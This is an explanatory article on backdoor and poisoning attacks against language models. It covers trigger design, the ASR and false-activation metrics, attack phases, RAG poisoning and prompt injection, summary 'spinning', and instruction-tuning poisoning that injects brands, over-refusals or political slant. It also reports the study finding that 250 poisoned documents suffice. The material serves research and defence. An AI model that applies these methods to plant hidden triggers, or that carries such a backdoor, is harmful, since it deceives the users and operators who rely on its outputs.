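# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on language models that write, plan and verify

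## What is a backdoor in a language model?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger makes the model produce something an attacker chose in advance, such as a wrong label or insecure code, but the model otherwise works as its users expect. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set by training on large amounts of text. Few users train a model themselves; most download a finished one or use one over the internet. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest public repository, hosted over 288,640 language models in October 2025. Anyone who supplies a model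 or its training data could plant a backdoor.

The idea comes from image recognition. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first trojan in a neural network, in 2013, but most accounts start with BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to connect the patch with the wrong label. Researchers then attacked text classifiers, using rare words as triggers, and later models that write. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a shift from simple misclassification to jailbreaks (outputs that break a model's safety restrictions) and vulnerable code.

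### The definition

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$. Let $T$ be the trigger function, which takes an ordinary input and returns the same input with the trigger in it. A model with weights $\theta_p$ has a backdoor if

$$f(x;\theta_p) \approx f(x;\theta_c) \quad\text{and}\quad f(T(x);\theta_p) = y_t$$

where $\theta_c$ stands for the weights the model would have had without the attack, and $y_t$ is the output the attacker wants.

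An attacker who works through training gets both properties at once by adding two errors together. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, and Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, both write the objective in essentially this form:

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \mathcal{L}(f(T(x);\theta),y_t)\Big]$$

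Here $D_c$ is the clean part of the training data, $D_p$ is the part the attacker has altered, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the output moves away from the desired one. The first sum keeps the model good at its normal task, and the second trains it to produce the attacker's output when the trigger appears. *ELBA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, multiplies the second sum by a factor that sets the weight of the backdoor task relative to the normal one.

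The simplest case is a sentiment classifier, a model that reads a film review and answers "positive" or "negative". The attacker picks a short, meaningless string that rarely occurs in reviews, inserts it into a small share of the training reviews and labels those reviews negative. Because the string always comes with the same label, the model learns to rely on it. The trained model then labels a glowing review negative if it contains the string, but still labels the same review positive without it. The attacker chooses a rare string because a common word would set off the backdoor in everyday use, and people would notice.

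In this example, some of the altered reviews have plainly false labels, which a careful human reader could spot. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps a label that a human would agree with. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more altered examples but are more realistic, because the attacker doesn't need to control the labels.

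Now suppose a model summarises news articles, and the attacker wants every summary about a certain politician to be hostile. There is no single $y_t$, because thousands of different paragraphs would serve equally well. The second half of the definition therefore needs a test in place of a label. The attack works if $\phi(f(T(x);\theta_p))$ is high, where $\phi$ scores an output between 0 and 1 for the property the attacker wants. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, adopt this test from earlier work by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who called the wanted property a "meta-task". Deciding what counts as a good $\phi$ is harder for free text or an agent's actions than for labels.

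Training is also less direct, because the attacker can only supply sample paragraphs and the model has to learn what they have in common. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this makes generative tasks harder to attack than classification, where the model only has to link the trigger to one of a few labels. Cheng and colleagues agree that classifiers learn the link more easily, but suggest that large language models may be more vulnerable because of their size and their tendency to follow instructions.

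Triggers, like targets, have become more varied. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers made of characters, words, whole sentences, punctuation, sentence structure and writing style, as well as triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates triggers that depend on surface patterns from those that depend on meaning, such as any question on a chosen topic. *You Are the Trigger* cites a case in which the trigger is somebody fine-tuning the model.

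With a topic trigger, the attacker may not need to change the input. In the news example, an ordinary reader who asks for a summary about the politician unknowingly activates the backdoor and causes the harm. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, since $T(x)=x$. A rare string, by contrast, usually activates a backdoor only when someone puts it into the input.

Models learn many links between features of the input and features of the output. The definition counts such a link as a backdoor if an attacker put it there, whatever its form. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without assumptions about the attack.

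### Measuring an attack

Researchers report three numbers for almost every attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, $|D_p|/|D|$, where $D$ is the whole training set. Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does its normal task when no trigger is present; for a classifier this is plain accuracy. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For $n$ test inputs and one target label,

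$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(T(x_i);\theta_p) = y_t\,\}}{n}$$

Suppose the attacker alters 100 of 10,000 training reviews, a poisoning rate of 1%. A researcher then takes 500 positive reviews that the model has never seen, adds the trigger to each, and finds that the model labels 480 of them negative. The ASR is 480/500, or 96%. On 1,000 reviews without the trigger, the backdoored model gets 918 right, and a model trained on unaltered data gets 922. Clean performance falls from 92.2% to 91.8%, which nobody would notice in use.

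The choice of test cases can distort the ASR. If the researcher had added the trigger to 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, a model with no backdoor that labelled every review correctly would have had an ASR of 50%, because half the reviews were already negative. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the label flip rate, which counts only inputs that did not already belong to the target class. Zhao and colleagues treat the two measures as the same, so readers comparing figures from different papers have to check which inputs each paper counted.

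According to Fendley and colleagues, a higher poisoning rate raises the attack success rate (ASR) and lowers clean performance, though the ASR often levels off as more data is altered. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without its poisoning rate. They also define persistence as the ASR measured again after a change to the model, such as further training on clean data or a defence. Researchers use "stealthiness" less consistently, some for altered examples that are hard to detect and others for a low poisoning rate.

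### Data poisoning and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data but the victim controls the training. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure or the weights and gives the victim the finished model. Fendley and colleagues make this distinction because earlier papers had used "poisoning" for both, although they require different techniques and pose different risks.

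A data poisoner can place examples in a dataset and hope that the victim collects them, but can't choose the loss function or the length of training. Many papers on data poisoning give the attacker more power by assuming that they know the victim's training procedure and so can rehearse the attack. The poisoning rate constrains this attacker because every additional altered example has to get into somebody else's data.

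A model poisoner can alter as much data as they like, because the victim never sees it, and can also change the loss function or edit weights directly. But the victim may later train the model on their own data, and the attacker usually does not know what that data will be. Cheng and colleagues describe how attackers practise on substitute datasets so that the backdoor survives the victim's training.

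### Where attacks enter

Zhou and colleagues sort attacks by three phases of a model's life. The first is pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled text. Developers scrape much of that text from the public web, where outsiders can change it. An attacker can also publish their own pre-trained model for others to build on.

The second phase is fine-tuning, which adapts a pre-trained model to a task or a way of working. The datasets are much smaller, so the same hundred altered examples make up a far larger share. Research on backdoors often involves two kinds of fine-tuning. Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with suitable responses. It teaches a model that only continues text to carry out requests, including kinds of request not found in the training pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's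 answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third phase is inference, when the model is in use and its weights no longer change. An attacker at this stage has to work through the text the model processes, and several common techniques add to that text. In-context learning lets a model pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without training. An attacker who alters those examples can change the task. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a false step can carry through to the answer.

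Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents from a store and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The operator can update the system's knowledge without retraining, and so can an attacker who can write to the store. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it plans, calls a tool such as a search engine and reads the result. Its trajectory is the full sequence of thoughts, tool calls and observations on one task. Any observation may come from a source that an attacker controls.

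A backdoor may enter a model in one phase and appear in another. Kandpal and colleagues attacked in-context learning by fine-tuning a model on altered data to plant a backdoor, but Zhou and colleagues classify this as an inference-phase attack.

### Do attacks without training count?

Researchers disagree on whether an attack that doesn't change the model's weights is a backdoor attack. Fendley and colleagues count only attacks on training or fine-tuning as poisoning, and their review excludes papers on attacking already trained models. Zhou and colleagues describe backdoors in general as training-time attacks, but they include a separate category for altered prompts, examples and retrieved documents. Zhao and colleagues also include a "no fine-tuning" class and call for more research on it. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term "poisoning" to attacks at the training stage and treat most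 of the rest as prompt injection.

Researchers classify PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants texts in a RAG system's document store, in very different ways. Zhou and colleagues call it an inference-phase backdoor attack, while Vassilev and colleagues place it under indirect prompt injection. The criteria of Fendley and colleagues exclude it from poisoning attacks.

A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, so untrusted text that reaches the prompt can work as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a web page or document that the system fetches. Every inference-phase attack that uses planted text to steer the model overlaps with prompt injection.

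A trigger makes an injected instruction conditional. Without one, the instruction takes effect whenever the model reads and obeys it, so an operator who tries a few ordinary inputs has a fair chance of seeing something wrong. An instruction that applies only when a certain phrase appears doesn't affect those inputs, so the system passes the same tests as a model with a backdoor in its weights. In a RAG system, retrieval can serve as the condition, because a planted document has no effect until someone's question causes the system to retrieve it.

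The argument for the wide definition is that the user faces the same conditional behaviour either way, and researchers can measure it with the same metrics, ASR and clean performance. The argument for the narrow definition is that the remedies differ, because every copy of the model carries a backdoor in its weights, while an operator can end an attack through a document by deleting the document. The attacker's position differs too, though the distinction is not always clear. For example, Wang and colleagues hid an instruction in a chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into roles before the model reads it. Users download this file with the model, as they would download poisoned weights, but the attack works through an injected prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

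The sections below cover both kinds of attack. "Data poisoning" and "model poisoning" always refer to attacks on the process that produced the model. An "inference-phase attack" works through prompts, examples, retrieved documents, memory or the chat template, and leaves the weights unchanged.

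## Which tasks have been attacked, and what counts as success in each?

Researchers have put backdoors into language models used for most common tasks, from classifying reviews to operating software. Success is easy to check for a classifier, because the model either outputs the attacker's label or doesn't. Summaries, programs and plans need other tests, so an attack success rate (ASR) on one task may measure something different from an ASR on another.

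### From labels to actions

Early attacks on text classifiers, such as that of Kurita and colleagues (2020), used rare strings to force a chosen label. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Spinning Language Models* (2021), the first attacks on translation and similar tasks similarly forced a model to include a predetermined sequence of words in its output. Their own attack, which they call spinning, slants the whole output instead, for example by making a summary sound positive.

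In a dialogue, the attacker can spread the trigger over several messages. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a chatbot refuses one forbidden question and then answers another. According to Fendley and colleagues, Weeks and colleagues were the first to study attacks in which deployed chatbots learn to be toxic from abusive conversations with users. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) cites an attack by Rando and Tramèr that makes a model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

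In question answering, the attacker usually wants a particular false answer, which Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG produces by planting documents. Aghakhani and colleagues hid insecure code in the documentation of training examples so that a model would later suggest it. Xiang and colleagues attacked reasoning with BadChain, which adds a false step to the worked examples in a prompt. To attack agents, Yang and colleagues altered their intermediate reasoning, and Dong and colleagues poisoned a small add-on to a model so that the model sent phishing emails and ran unintended scripts.

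Some models judge what other models have written. Shi and colleagues planted a backdoor in one of these, a reward model. A fact-checker that returns "supported" or "refuted" is a classifier in form, so an attacker would aim to make it return the wrong verdict. Zhao and colleagues list representative attacks, as does *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025), but neither list includes an attack on a fact-checker.

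The table gives the most natural success test for each goal. Individual studies often use variants.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Success test | Representative study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A chosen label | The label matches | Kurita and colleagues |
| Translation and summarisation | A chosen slant | A classifier finds the slant in the output | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov |
| Question answering | A chosen answer to a chosen question | The response gives that answer | Zou and colleagues |
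| Dialogue | Compliance with harmful requests | A judge finds that the model complied | Rando and Tramèr |
| Code | An insecure suggestion | The code has the flaw and still works | Aghakhani and colleagues |
| Reasoning | A false step that changes the result | The final answer is the attacker's | Xiang and colleagues |
| Planning | A changed intermediate step | The plan contains that step | Yang and colleagues |
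| Tool use | A harmful action | The agent makes the attacker's tool call | Dong and colleagues |
| Judging | A better score for a chosen output | The score or ranking changes | Shi and colleagues |

### How much research covers each task

Research on training-time attacks leans towards classification, but the surveys give only rough figures. Fendley and colleagues found 65 papers on poisoning language models and write that many test sentiment analysis and classification. They place 26 of the papers under "unique tasks", which include code, toxic chatbots, human feedback and image generation. Some of the other 39 also fall outside classification, because they attack instruction-tuned models that write free text. The review excluded attacks on agents and attacks at inference time, so its figures don't measure how common those are.

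Xu and Parhi list ten attacks that they call input-based, three on reasoning and three on agents. However, they sort attacks by method, and their input-based group includes PoisonedRAG and two attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhao and colleagues say that existing work on attacking parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, focuses mainly on classification.

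Recent papers also lean towards classification. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a training loss that strengthens backdoors and tests it with ten attack methods on three model architectures. All the tests use sentiment, toxicity or topic classification, and the paper leaves generation systems to future research. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) extends the tests of BGMAttack, an attack validated on classification, to text generation.

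Defences have a similar gap, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) calls for ones that also work on generation models. Some older methods cannot transfer to these models. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for the smallest change that moves inputs from one class to another, but Fendley and colleagues point out that a code generator usually has no natural classes. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tests its defence more widely, on three classification datasets and two generation tasks, sentiment steering and targeted refusal (in which the trigger makes the model decline a request).

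These sources show that many tasks can be attacked, but they are a poor basis for ranking those tasks by risk. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* makes the related criticism that earlier surveys and a benchmark of more than 200 experiments document which attacks exist but do not explain why some behaviours are easier to induce than others.

### Concrete tasks and meta-tasks

Fendley and colleagues call the attacker's goal a concrete task if it is a fixed operation on the output, such as changing a label or inserting a particular word. They call it a meta-task if success depends on a property of the output, scored by the function $\phi$ introduced above.

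Attacks on the same application can involve a concrete task or a meta-task. For example, an attacker who wants a code model to use one particular outdated encryption function has a concrete task, and searching the model's output for the function's name will test it. If the attacker would accept any security flaw, the goal is a meta-task, and the test needs a tool or a person able to recognise flaws.

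To cover both cases, Fendley and colleagues define a success function $F(y,y')$, which compares the correct output $y$ with the model's output $y'$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. For a targeted concrete task, $F=1$ if $y'=y_t$, the attacker's chosen output. For an untargeted one, $F=1$ if $y'\neq y$, so any wrong answer counts. For a meta-task, $F=\phi(y')$. The ASR is the average over $n$ triggered inputs:

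$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F\big(y_i,\,f(T(x_i);\theta_p)\big)$$

If $\phi$ gives partial scores, very different attacks can have the same average. Suppose one attack makes all 100 replies mildly insulting, scoring 0.6 each, and another makes 60 replies fully insulting, scoring 1 each, and leaves 40 polite, scoring 0. Both have an ASR of 60%. If the researcher instead counts every score above 0.5 as a success, the first attack's ASR rises to 100% and the second's stays at 60%.

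### Spinning a summary

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's main example, the attacker wants the model to write a positive summary of any article that mentions a certain name. The summary must also fit the article well enough for readers to accept it. This is possible because an article has many acceptable summaries, so the model can produce one that suits the attacker. A review classifier can't be attacked this way, because each review has one correct label and the attacker's label contradicts it.

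The attacker has no ready supply of positive summaries to train on, especially if the name belongs to a new politician or product, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a sentiment classifier to guide the training. The classifier takes words as input, but a summariser in training outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each position. Picking one word per position would prevent the classifier's error from being backpropagated to the summariser's weights.

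They solved this by feeding the classifier "pseudo-words". A classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A pseudo-word is an average of these embeddings, weighted by the summariser's probabilities. If the summariser gives "superb" a probability of 70% and "adequate" 30%, the classifier receives a blend in those proportions. Training can then shift the proportions towards the more positive word.

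In the notation used above, the training objective is

$$\ell=\alpha L_{\text{main}}(x)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{meta}}(T(x),z)+\frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha L_{\text{main}}(T(x))+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{meta}}(x,\bar z)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{main}}$ is the error on the summarising task, and $L_{\text{meta}}$ is the distance between the summary's sentiment and a given label. The wanted label is $z$ and its opposite is $\bar z$. The terms outside the brackets train the model to summarise ordinary articles well and to be positive when the trigger appears. The terms inside keep triggered summaries accurate and stop the positive slant from appearing in summaries of other articles. $\alpha$ and $c$ set the relative weights of these terms.

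Model spinning is model poisoning because the attacker controls the loss. An attacker can also use a spun model to write slanted summaries for someone else's training set, which is data poisoning.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained BART, a model with 140 million weights, on 204,045 BBC articles and tested it on 11,332 others. They ran the spun model on each test article with and without the trigger. They also ran an unaltered model on the version with the trigger, to measure how often the property the attacker wanted appeared without the attack. They repeated the experiment with different properties.

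| Wanted property | Unaltered model | Spun model with trigger | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | 24.1 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% | 14.8 |
| Toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 |
| Insulting | 8.0% | 21.4% | 13.4 |
| Implies success | 14.6% | 43.4% | 28.8 |
| Implies disaster | 9.3% | 47.6% | 38.3 |

Negative spin has the highest ASR, at 73.6%, but more than half of the unaltered model's summaries already counted as negative. The attack changed far more summaries when the goal was to imply disaster. Reports of a meta-task's ASR should therefore include the unaltered model's rate. The effect also depended on the data. Positive spin gained 23.5 points on short dialogues but only 2.5 on a collection from 38 news publishers.

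The same classifier guided the training and graded the output, which is another weakness of the results. The model may have learned partly to write text that the classifier scores as positive rather than text that people would find positive. In a related experiment with GPT-2, an early text generator, 94.4% of triggered outputs counted as positive. One sample opens with a killing and uses "fantastic" three times in four sentences.

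### Testing what a model writes

Exact match counts a success only when the output equals the attacker's target, which works well for labels and numbers. Zhao and colleagues reproduce a BadChain example in which the model adds a multiplication at the end and answers 23.1 instead of the correct 11. An output of 23.1 is strong evidence of the attack, since ordinary mistakes would rarely produce that number, but exact match would miss a reply of "about 23". A test that counts any wrong answer would also count ordinary mistakes, so a model that normally gets 20% of its problems wrong would have an ASR of 20% without any backdoor.

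String containment is a looser test that counts a success when the target words appear anywhere in the response. Xu and Parhi illustrate PoisonedRAG with a system that should name Tim Cook as head of Apple but names Bill Gates after the attack. A containment test for "Bill Gates" would also count a reply that quotes the planted document and rejects it, but would miss one that says "the founder of Microsoft". Jailbreak tests that look for the absence of refusal phrases have a similar problem, because they would count a nonsense reply as a success.

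A judge model can read a response for its meaning, which suits meta-tasks, but its mistakes enter the ASR. Suppose an attack really succeeds in 10% of cases. The judge recognises 90% of the successes, and wrongly reports success in 10% of the failures. The reported ASR is then

$$0.10\times0.90+0.90\times0.10=0.18$$

or nearly twice the true figure. The error is worst for rare behaviours, because there are so many failures for the judge to misread. Researchers can estimate it by having people label a sample of the responses, and by running the judge on the output of a model with no backdoor.

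Fendley and colleagues note that generated code must also still compile after the attack. A suggestion that contains the flaw but doesn't run will probably never reach a finished program, so testing only for the flaw overstates the danger.

### Testing what an agent does

For agents, the simplest test is action match, which counts an attack as successful if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wanted. The researcher has to decide how much of the call must match. If an agent calls the email tool as the attacker intended but writes to the wrong address, the attack counts as successful only if the test checks just the tool's name and not the full call. Even a full match shows only that the agent attempted the action, because the call may fail or the system may block it.

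As with labels, some target actions would occur even without an attack. For example, an unaltered shopping agent that chose at random among five similar brands would buy the attacker's brand 20% of the time.

Under a stricter test, an attack succeeds only if the attacker achieves the whole goal. For PoisonedRAG, the system must fetch the planted text, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Xu and Parhi call these conditions retrieval and generation. If the system fetches the text for 90% of the target questions, and the text misleads the model in 80% of those cases, the whole attack succeeds in $0.9\times0.8=72\%$ of cases. A researcher who put the text straight into the prompt would report 80%. The gap between per-step and overall success grows with the number of steps. An agent that has to complete four steps, each with a 90% chance of success, completes all four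 only 66% of the time.

An agent may follow the attacker's instruction but fail to complete the attacker's whole goal because it is bad at the task. A low success rate on the whole goal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent resists the attack. A more capable agent with the same backdoor would score higher, so a useful report gives the success rate for each step as well as for the whole goal.

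### Clean performance and false activations

For text, researchers usually measure clean performance by comparing the model's output with one written by a person. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, counts the words or word pairs that the two texts share, or measures their longest shared sequence. BLEU, the standard for translation, averages the matches for sequences of one to four words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that neither measures truthfulness or coherence. Zhao and colleagues note that there is still no single standard for assessing generative tasks.

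A slanted sentence can score well on ROUGE-1, which combines precision and recall for single words. If the reference summary is "The minister resigned on Monday", the output "The minister resigned in disgrace on Monday" contains all five reference words and two others. Its precision is 5/7 and its recall is 5/5, so its score is 0.83. The neutral paraphrase "A cabinet member stepped down Monday" shares only one word with the reference and scores 0.18.

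In the spinning experiments, the unaltered model's summary of an article about an escaped lion had a ROUGE-1 score of 47.6 out of 100. A model trained to insult wrote "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa" and scored 56.2. Across the whole BBC test set, positive spin lowered the score on triggered articles by only 1.5 points, from 41.7 to 40.2.

ROUGE can also fail to reveal a change in sentiment on inputs without the trigger. The unaltered model wrote positive summaries for 83.6% of a set of American patents. The spun model did so for only 44.3% of the patents without the trigger, probably because its training objective pushes untriggered summaries towards the opposite sentiment. ROUGE-1 fell only from 40.1 to 39.4.

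Clean performance also depends on which tasks the researcher checks. According to Zhao and colleagues, an attack by Kandpal and colleagues had a high attack success rate (ASR) but harmed the model's translations. Testing only the attacked task could miss such damage.

The false-activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the attacker's behaviour still appears:

$$\mathrm{FAR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F\big(y_i,\,f(x_i;\theta_p)\big)$$

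A backdoor that misfires once in 1,000 requests barely changes a model's accuracy, but a service with a million requests a day would produce 1,000 strange outputs daily, and somebody would probably investigate. For a meta-task, the misfire rate should be compared with the unaltered model's rate, as with the attack success rate (ASR). The spun BBC model wrote positive summaries for 40.3% of articles without the trigger, but the unaltered model did so for 41.2%, so there is no sign that the backdoor caused the positive summaries.

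The rate also depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. Xu and Parhi describe the Composite Backdoor Attack, which needs several trigger parts in different places in the prompt. The attacker also trains the model on prompts with only some of the parts, so that it learns to ignore incomplete triggers. Ordinary inputs rarely contain any of the parts, so a test of whether this training worked also needs prompts with only some of them.

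### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack works in 8% of runs, the chance that it fails 32 times in a row is $0.92^{32}$, or about 7%, so it succeeds at least once in 32 runs about 93% of the time. Two papers could therefore correctly report ASRs of 8% and 93% for the same attack, if one measures success per run and the other counts at least one success in 32 runs.

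The higher figure is appropriate if the attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, for example against an agent that runs the same job every hour and could leak a password on any run. It overstates the risk to a user who asks one question and reads one answer.

The formula also assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the attack always works on 8% of prompts and never on the rest. The success rate is then 8% whether each prompt is run once or 32 times, because repetition doesn't help on the rest. Real attacks can fall anywhere between these extremes, so researchers have to repeat the runs on each prompt rather than calculate the result from an average.

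Repeated attempts also make the target behaviour more likely to appear by chance. If a model with no backdoor produces it in 0.5% of runs, it will do so at least once in 32 runs about 15% of the time. For a fair comparison, the unaltered model therefore needs the same number of attempts as the backdoored one.

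## How does poisoned training data change the text and code a model writes?

Poisoned training data contains examples of the behaviour an attacker wants, and a model trained on them often shows the same behaviour on inputs it has never seen. The victim, unaware of the attack, trains the model in the ordinary way, and the model learns both its normal task and the attacker's exception to it.

### Why a few examples can teach a rule

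The training objective given earlier adds the error on the clean examples $D_c$ to the error on the poisoned examples $D_p$. For a model that writes text, the usual error is the negative logarithm of $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model gives to the response $y$ after the prompt $x$:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

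Here the prompts in $D_p$ already contain the trigger. The victim sees one dataset and one sum, and only the attacker knows which examples come from $D_p$.

To find the model that minimises both parts, suppose that a response either shows the attacker's behaviour or doesn't. Let $q_0$ be the probability of the behaviour without the trigger and $q_1$ the probability with it. For $N_c$ clean examples, none of which contains the trigger, and $N_p$ poisoned ones, the loss becomes

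$$-N_c\log(1-q_0)-N_p\log q_1$$

The first term is smallest at $q_0=0$ and the second at $q_1=1$. A model can minimise both by showing the behaviour exactly when the trigger is present, which gives a loss of zero. A model that ignores the trigger has to use a single probability $q$ for all inputs. With 990 clean examples and ten poisoned ones, the best choice is $q=0.01$, which gives a loss of about 56. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the model towards using the trigger.

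The best value of $q_1$ does not depend on $N_c$. A million more clean examples would leave it at 1, because none of them shows normal behaviour after the trigger. But if $N_b$ clean examples happen to contain the trigger, the best $q_1$ falls to $N_p/(N_p+N_b)$, which gives attackers another reason to choose rare triggers.

This calculation identifies the behaviour with the lowest loss, but not how quickly training reaches it or how the model responds to triggered prompts that differ from the poisoned ones. Memorising ten prompts and their answers would bring the loss to zero, and so would learning a rule. A large model already represents topics, languages and tones, so linking one of these to a new behaviour may be easier than memorising, but only experiments can show how widely the behaviour generalises to other prompts.

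### Steering text through instruction tuning

Many instruction-tuning datasets come from volunteers or other models. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) tests two attacks on such data. In content injection, the attacker wants the model to mention a brand (McDonald's in the paper's tests). In over-refusal, the attacker wants the model to decline ordinary requests with a believable excuse.

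In both attacks, the attacker has a second language model answer ordinary questions with an extra instruction, such as to mention the brand. The attacker then removes the instruction and keeps the questions and answers as training data. Each poisoned example looks like a normal question with a slightly odd answer, and a model that trains on enough of them behaves as if it had been given the instruction.

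Shu and colleagues trained OPT, a family of openly available models, in sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of the 52,000 training examples and tested the models on human-written questions from a different collection. Brand mentions increased with the poisoning rate, and the larger models mentioned the brand more often. One model listed McDonald's first when asked for Sweden's most famous companies. But size alone doesn't explain how vulnerable a model is. The 1.3-billion-weight model learned to refuse fastest, and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights was less affected by content injection, the attack that produced the brand mentions, than an OPT model of similar size at poisoning rates up to 5%.

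The poisoned answers were fluent. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so fluent text usually has a low score. The original answers scored 3.90, those with the brand 4.86, and a cruder version that inserted the brand at random 7.38. GPT-4 rated answers to a standard set of questions out of 10, and gave clean answers 8.07, answers with the brand 7.95 and refusals 4.36. Filtering a dataset by quality would probably catch many of the refusals but few of the answers with the brand.

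Neither attack has a trigger, so these are poisoning attacks but not backdoors. The models can show the behaviour on any question, so a company would soon notice that its chatbot kept mentioning the same restaurant.

Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, added a condition. Their backdoored model answers as if somebody had attached an extra instruction, the virtual prompt, to the user's question, but only in situations the attacker has chosen. If $s$ is the virtual prompt, $x\oplus s$ is the question with $s$ attached, and $X_t$ is the set of questions that fit the chosen situation, the attacker wants

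$$f(x;\theta_p)\approx\begin{cases}f(x\oplus s;\theta_c) & \text{if } x\in X_t\\ f(x;\theta_c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the main example, the attack aims to make the model describe Joe Biden negatively when asked about him. Poisoning 52 examples, or 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers to such questions from 0% to 40%, so the attack probably caused nearly all of them.

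In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, to answer questions about a political topic with a consistent left-leaning or right-leaning slant. Between 100 and 500 examples could shift a model's opinions, and the shift carried over to unrelated topics.

This makes the slant more powerful but harder to confine. The loss calculation suggests that an attacker could confine it by including ordinary answers on other topics, which keep $q_0$ low. Yan and colleagues mixed their 52 poisoned examples with about 52,000 that showed normal behaviour.

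Since then, researchers have moved from showing that steering is possible to measuring what it depends on. Some study how a bias passes from one model to another. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chaudhari and colleagues that as few as 25 poisoned examples could bias a model, and that the bias could grow when a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Others study how many poisoned examples an attacker needs as training sets get larger.

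### The 250-document study

Earlier work on poisoning pre-training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. This would make large models hard to attack, because the attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

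The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model's training data contained about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

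The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200; an increase of 50 already indicates visibly damaged text. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

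Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours and stages of training.

| Stage | Model | Behaviour after the trigger | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training from scratch | 600 million to 13 billion weights | Gibberish | 250 documents work and 100 don't |
| Resumed pre-training | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Switching from English to German | The number of poisoned examples mostly determines the ASR, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% |
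| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Complying with harmful requests | The ASR changes little between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples |
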